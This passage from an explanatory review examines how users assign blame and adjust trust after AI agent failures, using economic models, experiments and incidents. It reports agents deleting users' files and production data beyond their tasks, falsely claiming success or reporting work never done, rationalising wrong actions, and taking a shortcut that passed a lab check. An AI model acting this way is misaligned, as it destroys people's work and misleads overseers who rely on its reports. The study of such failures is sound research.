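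For the Boston booking, the theory suggests that users should lose little trust in the agent if they blame an outdated timetable, and that they should lose more if they blame a lasting habit of the agent than if they blame a single slip. Misplaced blame can therefore lower trust in a good agent or preserve trust in a bad one.

*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) tested part of this idea in two experiments. An extensive apology made the cause seem less likely to recur, which made the wrongdoer seem fairer and led to more trust. Compensation and structural changes worked in the same way.

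Summer Yue's agent also promised not to repeat its mistake, but updating its software or narrowing its permissions would do more to prevent another failure. If users respond to agents as people responded in these experiments, a good apology might restore their trust without any such change.

### How a small error can grow

A misattribution can also distort what a user learns from later tasks. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, model a person who is overconfident about one thing, such as their own ability, while learning about another that they cannot observe directly, such as how good a teammate is. One of their examples has this form:

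output = a + f − L|e − f|

Here, a stands for the quality of the user's instructions, f for the agent's ability and e for how much the user delegates. Output falls by L for each unit of difference between e and f. The user does best when e equals f, because delegating less wastes some of the agent's ability and delegating more gives it work it cannot do. The user observes only the output and how much they delegated. Heidhues and colleagues do not discuss AI agents, so this application of their model is only an illustration.

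Suppose that a is 5, f is 10 and L is 0.5. The user starts with the correct belief that f is 10 but wrongly thinks that a is 6. They delegate 10 and expect an output of 16, but get 15. Because they never doubt their instructions, they look for a lower value of f that would explain the result:

6 + f − 0.5(10 − f) = 15, so f = 9.33

The user concludes that the agent is a little weaker than they thought and that they gave it slightly too much to do. They delegate 9.33 next time. That is too little, so the output falls to 14.67, again less than they expected.

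| Round | Amount delegated | Expected output | Actual output | New estimate of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 9.33 | 15.33 | 14.67 | 8.89 |
| 3 | 8.89 | 14.89 | 14.44 | 8.59 |
| 4 | 8.59 | 14.59 | 14.30 | 8.40 |
| Eventually | 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

The user's estimate of the agent settles at 8. At that point they expect an output of 14 and get 14, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake. They have turned an error of 1 about their instructions into an error of 2 about the agent. Their own restrictions also lowered the output by 1, which they took as further evidence against the agent.

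The user's wrong estimate became less accurate because they could act on it by changing how much they delegated. Otherwise, the estimate would have stopped at 9.33 and the output would have stayed at 15.

The spiral goes further when choosing the right amount matters more. With L at 0.8, the estimate falls to 5 and the output to 11. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that the greater the loss from a wrong choice, the further a person's belief ends up from the truth.

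The user may also give up on the agent partway through. Suppose they could produce an output of 14.5 by doing the work themselves. After four rounds they expect only 14.40 from the agent, so they stop using it. A user with a realistic view of their instructions would have kept using the agent and got 15. Overconfidence can therefore make people abandon a good option too soon, although it is usually thought to make them persist too long.

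One way out is to delegate the full 10 again. At the end of the spiral, the user would expect this to produce 13 but would get 15. If a is 6, no single value of f can explain both the 15 and the earlier 14, so the user would have grounds to question their instructions. In the model, they never make this comparison because they see no reason to try.

### Users who underrate their instructions

A user who believes that a is 4 expects 14 in the first round and gets 15, so they raise their estimate of the agent from 10 to 12. This leads them to delegate too much, and they get 14 instead of the 16 they now expect. They then lower their estimate to 10.67, where it stays because the expected and actual outputs are both 14.67. The lasting loss is only a third of a point.

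Underconfidence does less harm here because its two effects oppose each other. Underrating their own instructions makes users think better of the agent, but the losses from delegating too much make them think worse of it. For overconfident users, both effects make the agent look worse.

*Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021) uses a different model and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In it, overconfident people become dissatisfied with their environment too easily, but trying other environments helps them revise their view of themselves. Underconfident people can stay in a poor environment and keep losing out. A user who always blames their own prompts might likewise keep a poor agent for a long time. Which model fits better depends on whether users reconsider their own skill and how readily they try other agents.

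### How well the model fits delegation

The worked example leaves out random variation in the output. Heidhues and colleagues include it and prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs still settle where the model predicts. They also use a smooth loss function, whereas the absolute value in the example has a sharp corner where e equals f.

For delegation within a team, they use a different formula. In it, output is the delegator's ability multiplied by a quantity that falls with more delegation, plus the teammate's ability multiplied by a quantity that rises. The spiral can occur there too, because it makes sense to delegate more when the teammate is more able and less when the delegator is. But a in that formula is how well someone does the work themselves, which may have little to do with how well they write requests.

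The quality of instructions could also change how much a user should delegate. A clear request probably makes it worth delegating more, which the worked example ignores. According to Heidhues and colleagues, the spiral still occurs if the best choice depends much more on f than on a.

Misplaced blame does no lasting harm to decisions that depend only on the combined effect of the instructions and the agent. For example, how carefully a user should check a ticket may depend on the overall chance that it is wrong, whoever is at fault. A user who overrates their own requests and underrates the agent can still estimate that chance correctly from past results.

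Managers and employees can fall into a similar pattern. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of what management writers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a disappointed manager tightens control and assigns duller work, the employee loses motivation, and performance drops further. Restrictions can also make an AI agent perform worse, even though it has no motivation to lose. If a user stops the agent from opening files after one late flight, it can no longer look up the session time in the conference programme.

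### Testing the model with a hidden number

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2022), Götte and Kozakiewicz tested the model in a laboratory with 171 men, mostly university students. The men took an intelligence test and, a week later, estimated their rank. They then had four attempts in each round to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10.

After a guess, participants saw a score that depended on their test rank, the hidden number and how far the guess was from that number. A low score could mean a low number or a low rank, much as a failed booking can mean a weak agent or a weak request. Participants had tables showing which combinations fitted each score, so they did not need to do the algebra.

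In half of the rounds, the feedback was based on the latest guess. In the rest, it was always based on the first guess, so later feedback contained nothing new. The table shows how far the average guess moved above or below the hidden number after the first attempt.

| Participants and feedback | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, feedback on latest guess | −3.68 | −4.25 | −4.52 |
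| Overconfident, feedback on first guess only | −3.35 | −2.96 | −2.99 |
| Underconfident, feedback on latest guess | +2.79 | +1.33 | +1.27 |
| Underconfident, feedback on first guess only | +3.49 | +3.08 | +3.20 |

More information made the overconfident participants less accurate, as the model predicts, and helped the underconfident ones correct about half of their initial error. Low ability alone cannot explain this pattern. The overconfident participants had scored much lower on the intelligence test, but they did not become less accurate when the later feedback was uninformative.

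For overconfident participants, the effect was about 40% smaller than the model predicted, mainly, it seems, because some of them lowered their opinion of themselves. Their average overestimate fell from 29.4 to 16.5 percentile points during the session, although almost 80% were still overconfident at the end. Users who discover that their requests are worse than they thought could escape the spiral in the same way.

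Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran a version with 155 people in which the score depended on another person's test rank. Participants who overestimated that person's rank ended up 1.14 closer to the hidden number, on average, than those who overestimated their own. Protecting self-esteem therefore made the errors worse but was not their only cause. By analogy, a user who trusts a colleague's request template too much may also misjudge an agent, but may find it easier to admit that the template was bad than if they had written it themselves.

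### People who overrate their partner too

People may find it harder to disparage a partner's ability than a hidden number. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave participants feedback that combined their own ability with a teammate's. Participants were biased in how they updated their beliefs, but they did not simply blame the teammate. They gave more weight to good feedback than to bad when judging both themselves and their partner, according to King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024).

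In the experiment, 426 students took a quiz and then learned how well their team had done. When later allowed to swap partners, those with a human partner hesitated even when a different partner might have been better. A user who thinks this way about an agent would keep both a weak agent and a weak request, whereas the overconfident user in the Heidhues model would eventually drop a good agent.

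Students paired with a "virtual robot" instead of a person gave similar weight to good and bad feedback and ended up with more accurate beliefs about themselves. One of the researchers, Zahra Murad, suggested that overconfidence may be less of a problem for employees who work with "a robot or an AI tool".

That may be too optimistic for AI agents. According to the paper's abstract, a random factor replaced the teammate, so the robot was probably closer to a computer-generated random number than to a system making choices. In a further experiment, Coutts and colleagues found more distortion when outcomes came from human actions. An agent that discusses the task and explains its choices might seem more like a teammate than a random number does, but these experiments didn't include one.

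### Failures that teach the user too little

Users who blame the environment can make the opposite mistake and learn too little about the agent. In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) argue that it is rational to learn less from a bad result if something hidden probably caused it. They tested this in two experiments, with 80 and 255 people.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants in the task imagined they were mining for gold. They repeatedly chose between two mines and received either gold or rocks. Hidden agents (characters in the game, not AI agents) could interfere with the results, and the researchers varied how they did so. Participants learned less about a mine from results that a hidden agent was likely to have caused.

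This is a sound way to learn when the hidden cause is real. The Boston user should lose little trust in the agent over a flight that the airline rescheduled without telling the travel site. But if the user wrongly suspects the site, the same reasoning leads them to keep trusting a bad agent.

Suppose a user sees an agent complete 8 of 10 tasks, then only 5 of the next 10. The agent caused all five of the later failures, but the user thinks each was 80% likely to have been caused by a website. If the user counts each one as a fifth of a failure, the agent's record looks like 13 successes in 16 tasks, or 81%, when it is actually 13 in 20, or 65%. The agent seems slightly more reliable than it did after the first 10 tasks, although it has become worse.

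People seem prone to misplacing blame. *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* reports an experiment with a hand-eye coordination task in which rewards depended on either skill or chance. Participants credited their successes to skill and blamed their failures on chance, and this affected their later decisions. They were also overconfident when they blamed something external. *When success doesn't stick* reports that people with higher self-esteem were more likely to attribute disappointing feedback to an external agent and discount the feedback.

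Those participants were judging their own performance, but the Boston user is judging an agent's. A user who blames the website excuses both the agent and themselves, so the self-serving bias could lead them to keep using a poor agent and repeating a poor request.

### Correcting the wrong decision

When several AI systems contribute to one result, a user can also correct the wrong one. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each minute, they decided how many of their five aircraft to launch to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One adviser made recommendations about defence and the other about attack. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and early decisions affected what the player could do later.

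Defence timing affected the score more than attack timing did. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Yet after a game with a final score of zero, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late but kept the same defence strategy. They were much less likely to make that switch after a good game.

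Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They suggest that players thought they had lost because they had too few defenders, so they held aircraft back from the attack without fixing the defence. A user whose agents book flights and plan schedules might make a similar mistake by restricting the booking agent after a fault in the schedule.

However, the researchers inferred what players blamed from their moves. Players also rated their trust in each adviser and reported when they thought it had been wrong, but the analysis relies on moves and scores. A player who delayed the attack may have wanted to play more cautiously without blaming the attack adviser. The difficulty also changed between games, so some players may have been adapting to the new game instead of correcting mistakes from the last one.

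People can also blame something without acting on that judgement. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* compared age groups on a task with hidden agents. Children attributed more of the outcomes to those agents than adolescents and adults did, but made less use of that judgement when learning which choices were good, possibly because they were less sure of it. It is therefore hard to tell what someone blames from how they act after a failure, or to predict how they will act from what they say they blame.

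### Blame and willingness to delegate

*Blame Ascriptions Toward Autonomous Agents*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, provides a more direct link between blaming a machine and delegating less. It combines 34 interviews with an experiment using written scenarios. In the experiment, participants blamed an agent more when it seemed autonomous or hard to understand, and more blame was associated with less delegation.

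Blame and delegation are associated, but the association does not show that one causes the other. Someone who already disliked autonomous systems might both blame them more and use them less.

The interviews suggest that people blame agents for taking over control, confusing their judgement, causing moral harm and eroding their skills. Only some of these complaints are about what caused a particular failure. Someone who delegates less because they are losing their skills, for example, has not necessarily misplaced blame, and the agent may have done the job well.

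The thesis also argues that blame can help people diagnose what went wrong and change how they use or design an agent. It reports that reflection may reduce blame, though this is an improvement only if the agent did not deserve the blame.

### Regret after a successful result

Trust can fall even when the task succeeds. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

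The email task led to the sharpest drop in trust, to an average of 3.10, and the strongest wish for the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65. Students regretted that the agent had acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The submission check had higher stakes but did not produce the same response, apparently because students could verify the result.

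By Mayer's older account of trust, these students may have accepted the agent's ability but doubted its integrity, meaning its respect for limits. A record of successful tasks would not settle that doubt, because an agent could complete every booking correctly and still lose its user's trust by paying without asking.

It is less clear who was at fault. The students had to ask the agent to draft and send an email, but they didn't get a chance to read it before it was sent. If a competent assistant would have shown them a draft, the agent fell short, but if sending it straight away was a reasonable reading of the request, the instructions were underspecified. A student who blames the agent might stop using it for email, while one who blames the request could add "show me the draft first".

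The second response resembles the most common longer-term fix in Mittal and colleagues' survey. Users who respond this way keep using the agent, but that is little evidence of whether they trust it as much as before.

### What the studies measured

Each study with a machine covers only some of the steps from a failure to blame, then to trust, and then to the next delegation.

| Study | Measured | Inferred when applied to AI agents |
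|---|---|---|
| Coutts and colleagues | Beliefs about oneself and a partner or robot | That users would treat an AI agent like the robot |
| Parakh and Feigh | Players' moves and scores | Which adviser or decision the players blamed |
| *Blame Ascriptions Toward Autonomous Agents* | Blame and delegation in written scenarios | That blame causes less delegation in real use |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Ratings and comments after each task | That less trust leads to less delegation later |

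Even the last link, from trust to use, is uncertain. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded how often people delegated when an AI assistant was available. They asked 73 undergraduates to complete 16 tasks on a website, such as creating posts and deleting users. Fifty of the students had access to the assistant, and the researchers told 25 of those to rely on it as much as possible.

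Students' use of the assistant did not differ significantly between tasks that involved reading, creating, changing or deleting something. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. The riskier tasks may not have put students off because deleting a user from a test site has no real consequences. By contrast, the students who used OpenClaw gave very different trust ratings to different tasks. Dizon and colleagues caution that the number of messages sent to the assistant is an indirect measure of reliance and does not measure trust.

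If some people delegate far more than others from the start, a difference in delegation between users who blame the agent and users who don't could reflect old habits rather than an effect of blame. Researchers would need to record how much each person delegated before and after a failure, and to know what caused the failure.

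## What helps users place blame correctly?

The agent's own explanation is the easiest evidence to get after a failed task, because the user can ask what went wrong and get a plain-language answer within seconds. But Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data show that agents sometimes report work they never did. Even an agent that describes its actions accurately may be wrong about why it took them.

### Where an explanation comes from

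A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, from the conversation so far. The conversation usually includes the request, the tool calls and their results, so the model can often describe what happened. It does not include the calculations that led the model to choose one flight over another, so the model has to infer its reasons from the text, much as an outside reader would. The model has even less information if the software has condensed the conversation or the user asks in a new session.

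Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell when a user's words changed their answer. They asked eleven frontier models factual questions, each with an answer suggested by the user, and told the models to finish by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, they concluded that the suggestion had changed its answer if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and that the suggestion had not mattered if the model gave it at least three times.

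The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 for accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.50. The score averages two rates: how often a model acknowledged suggestions that had changed its answer, and how often it left out those that had not. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also acknowledged 23% of the suggestions that had not changed its answer, so it scored (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2, or 0.66.

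A suggestion is part of the user's instructions, so this is close to what a user wants to know after a failure, which is whether their own words caused it. The questions were short, and a long task would give the model many more possible causes to sort through. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the results of these removal tests, and the models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one of them to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning brought its score to 0.74 there but left it at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users read.

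### Apologies and justifications

Models seem readier to blame themselves than anything else. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices. In 603 sessions, including some where the model had matched the answers correctly, only four explanations blamed the text or another outside factor. Yet the text deserved some blame, because the teenager had written the most formal answer and the oldest writer the most casual one.

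Self-criticism did not indicate good judgement either. DeepSeek V4 mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%) when the answers came with no background information. Lee used only three texts and identified the types of explanation by searching for phrases, so the exact counts matter less than the broad finding that the models rarely mentioned causes outside themselves.

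Asking a model to explain an action can lead it to justify that action, even a wrong one. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models had to explain another agent's actions, all of which were wrong. Each model justified the action in at least 16 of its 20 cases, for example by presenting a bad decision as caution about costs. So a model may apologize for a failure when the user is angry but justify the same failure when the user is curious.

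If an agent is equally likely to give the same apology whatever caused the failure, then by Bayes' rule the apology is not evidence of the cause.

Users may be able to check an agent's account more reliably by presenting it as somebody else's. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models point out and reject a wrong claim more often when it appears to come from outside than when the same words are part of their own reasoning. A user could paste the account into a new session and ask whether the trace supports each claim. Asking the new session to explain the agent's behaviour would be riskier, because that kind of request led models to justify wrong actions.

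### The law professor's deleted files

In early November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude admitted this before Baude noticed. It named the deleted files, said it had not restored them, and asked whether he could recover them through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered all the files.

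The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* includes another message: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

Baude could check the first message by looking in his folders. The second added carelessness as the reason, which he could not check and which would fit almost any accidental deletion. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that the model version and how it accessed Baude's files are not public. Cross suggests that the failure could have come from a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions that were broader than intended, all of which are compatible with the confession.

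The instructions seem least likely to have caused the deletion. When people online asked Baude what he had told Claude to do, he replied that the task was just to update the page numbers in old notes, and no competent assistant would take that as a reason to delete the current syllabus. However, this is his summary of the request, not the request itself. The agent and the environment were probably both causes, since the files would have survived if the agent had not deleted them, or if its permissions had let it edit files but not delete them.

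The word "carelessness" could also mislead Baude about what to do next. A person's carelessness is usually a temporary lapse that more effort can prevent, so in Weiner's terms it is unstable and controllable. But if a bug in the file tools caused the deletion, the same request could delete the files again, even after the agent apologized.

An agent's account is more useful when it cites evidence the user can check. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after its coding agent had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude found a deletion command in the log that listed three project folders followed by "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone can find that command in the log and see what it would delete. The command doesn't explain why the agent added "~/", but it does show that the agent caused the damage, rather than, say, a failing disk.

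The PocketOS agent also confessed in writing, listing the safety rules it had broken. Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), who had asked for the confession, publicized it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, but attributed the disaster to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". So he did not treat the confession as a full explanation.

### When a machine blames itself or its user

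An explanation of a failure can restore trust without helping anyone find the cause. In *Critic, Compatriot, or Chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot then performed poorly and blamed either the person, the two of them as a team, or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself. Only the target of the blame differed between the groups, so this preference isn't evidence of which explanation was true.

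If people feel the same way about AI agents, honest accounts will sometimes be unpopular. An agent that tells the Boston traveller "your request did not mention the session" may be right and still annoy them. An agent that apologizes for a flight the airline had moved may make a better impression, but the user will think it misread the timetable. A developer who trains an agent on users' ratings therefore has a reason to make it apologize too often.

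Explanations that a system gives before it fails can also change how much people blame it. In *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues asked 410 people to decide which of 15 photographed mushrooms were safe to eat, with help from an AI app. About half also saw visual explanations of the app's verdicts, such as highlighted parts of the photograph. Everyone then imagined that a friend had fallen ill after eating a poisonous mushroom the app had recommended.

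Those who had seen the explanations blamed the AI less, rating its blame at 3.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.15 for the others, but they did not blame themselves significantly more. Everyone judged the same imagined mistake, so the lower rating was not more accurate. A second experiment with 501 people tested three kinds of explanation separately and found no significant effect on how much people blamed the AI or themselves. In Kim and Hinds's earlier robot study, explanations reduced blame for other people but not for the robot.

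In the second mushroom experiment, people blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the wrong verdict. This fits the path model, in which blame depends on whether someone could have prevented the harm. An explanation might therefore shift blame to users by making them feel they should have noticed the mistake, whether or not they realistically could have.

### Visible reasoning and long logs

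Many agents show their reasoning as they work, but reading it may not help users identify the cause of a failure. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They took the reasoning that two open models had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference.

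In one problem, about a runner named James who does several 60-metre sprints, the earlier sentence that mattered to the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, which is an obvious choice, changed nothing. A wrong arrival time in a booking agent's reasoning should be easier to spot, but the result still suggests that a sensible-looking line of reasoning is not a reliable guide to which parts of it affected the outcome.

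A more basic problem with complete logs is their length. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh studied the oversight of agents for the research institute Data & Society, partly by observing a computational biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. Passi and Singh also say that asking an agent to explain its reasons is a poor substitute for auditable records.

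At the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average and then average those across the group. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's check. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. If the same shortcut later failed on different flies, a scientist who had seen only the earlier success might well blame the new data.

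Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few well-chosen signs of trouble instead of everything. For another task, the laboratory's lead researcher looked at a graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Such signs can also miss errors. When an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks right. For the Boston booking, displaying the flight's arrival time next to the session time would immediately reveal a 1 p.m. arrival, but not an outdated timetable.

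### Five aids applied to the Boston booking

The table shows what five possible aids would reveal in each version of the Boston story.

| Aid | Agent ignored the programme | Request left out the session | Timetable was outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message naming the failing service | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the site reported no error |
| Agent states its reading of the request before booking | Either the session is missing from the statement, or the booking contradicts it | The statement sets no arrival time | The statement looks correct |
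| Agent asks a clarifying question | It asks for a time it already has, or asks nothing | The question reveals the gap | Nothing |
| User reruns the task with the session time added | It still fails on some runs | It usually succeeds | It fails until the site is correct |
| Review of the trace and the airline's own timetable | The agent opened the programme but sorted by price alone | The session time appears nowhere | The wrong time came from the site |

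Only the review separates all three versions, and it is also the aid that users are least likely to have.

### Reports that state their evidence

Error messages help when a service has visibly failed, provided the agent passes them on. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. The failures included unavailable web pages, missing attachments, crashed programs, refused permissions and out-of-date data. Most of these are environment faults, although a missing attachment can be the user's mistake. Every model could see the failure and only had to write a response to the user.

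| What the model had to do | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also admit limits and avoid unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

For example, if a travel site cut the agent off after 20 of 60 flights, the agent would have to report the cutoff to fill in the four fields, so the user would know that the environment had limited the search.

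How the user asks may also matter. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims of success reached 85% when the user insisted on a definite choice but were close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The tasks differed between these conditions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

These results cover only the report's honesty, since nobody asked users what they would blame after reading it. The format also cannot reveal a fault the agent never sees. For example, an agent that reads an outdated timetable with no warning on it would truthfully list the timetable's 8:15 a.m. time as evidence.

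### Checking the request before the work starts

An agent can state how it understands a request before acting, for example by writing "I will book the cheapest flight that arrives at any time on the 12th". Users can check this statement far more easily than an explanation given afterwards, because they know what they meant. The statement also helps them place blame later. If the agent books a flight that arrives on the 13th, it has departed from its stated plan. If it follows the plan but the user arrives too late for a session on the 12th, both could have noticed beforehand that the plan set no arrival time.

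However, users may approve the statement without reading it. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and they might treat a summary of their own request the same way. Their approval would then make them look responsible for a gap they never noticed.

Clarifying questions are harder to answer without thinking than approval requests, because the user has to supply information. The answers also leave a record. Once the user has said that the session starts at 10 a.m., a missing session time can no longer explain a late booking. The tests by Pu, Trinh and their colleagues show that answers to such questions help agents finish tasks, but they did not measure whether anyone could explain the remaining failures.

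Users learn much less when the agent doesn't ask a question, because it may have had everything it needed or may have failed to notice that something was missing.

### Reruns and removal tests

Rerunning the task with one thing changed is the only one of the five aids that both tests a cause directly and needs no help from the developer. Companies do this more carefully by replaying a failure with saved data. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming something in an agent's history requires running the alternative.

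Users could borrow the rule that Zhou and colleagues applied to suggestions, which required at least three of four results to match and treated an even split as undecided. Suppose an agent ignores arrival times on half its runs, whatever the request says. The chance that a reworded request succeeds at least three times out of four is then 5/16, or 31%, so the user could easily credit new wording that made no difference. If the user also runs the original request four times and requires at least three failures, the chance of being misled falls to about 10%, but the test then requires eight runs for one flight.

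Developers can look for causes inside a single run if they can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible actions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal an agent's history to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the probability of the action it eventually took:

gain from a step = log(probability after the step) − log(probability before it)

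In an invented example, the probability that the agent books the 1 p.m. flight is 5% after the request, 6% after it opens the conference programme and 60% after it sees the list of fares. The gain is 0.18 for the programme and 2.30 for the fares, so the fares influenced the choice more. The method then removes individual sentences from the most influential step to see which ones mattered.

In one of the eight cases that Qian and colleagues constructed, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. Their method traced the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. A customer who saw only the refund might have thought they had phrased the question badly. The method finds what made an action likely, but somebody still has to decide whether that influence was a fault, since some influences are appropriate. For example, a list of fares ought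 to influence which flight an agent books.

### Incident reviews

After a serious failure, a review can gather records that no single person has. In the case of Baude's files, a few records would be enough to answer most of the questions the confession left open.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact request | Whether anything in it could have suggested moving or replacing files |
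| The agent's tool calls | Whether the agent chose to delete the files or an editing tool removed them by mistake |
| The text the model had just read | Whether it knew that one of the files was the current syllabus |
| The permission settings | Who had allowed deletion, and whether Baude knew |

Passi and Singh recommend that organizations secure access to such records and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so that they do not depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong. They also want organizations to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who can demand disclosure. Otherwise, they warn, users become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Their recommendations rest on fieldwork and interviews, which can show why reviews are difficult but do not measure how often a review finds the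 right cause.

A review should list every condition that contributed to the failure, without forcing the shares to add up to 100%. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), students rated how responsible operators, developers and the AI were for automation failures, and the ratings added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson took this as a sign that the students were not wholly rational, but a total above 100% can be correct under Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. In the case of Baude's syllabus, a bug in the agent's file tools should still be fixed even if the agent's permissions are narrowed.
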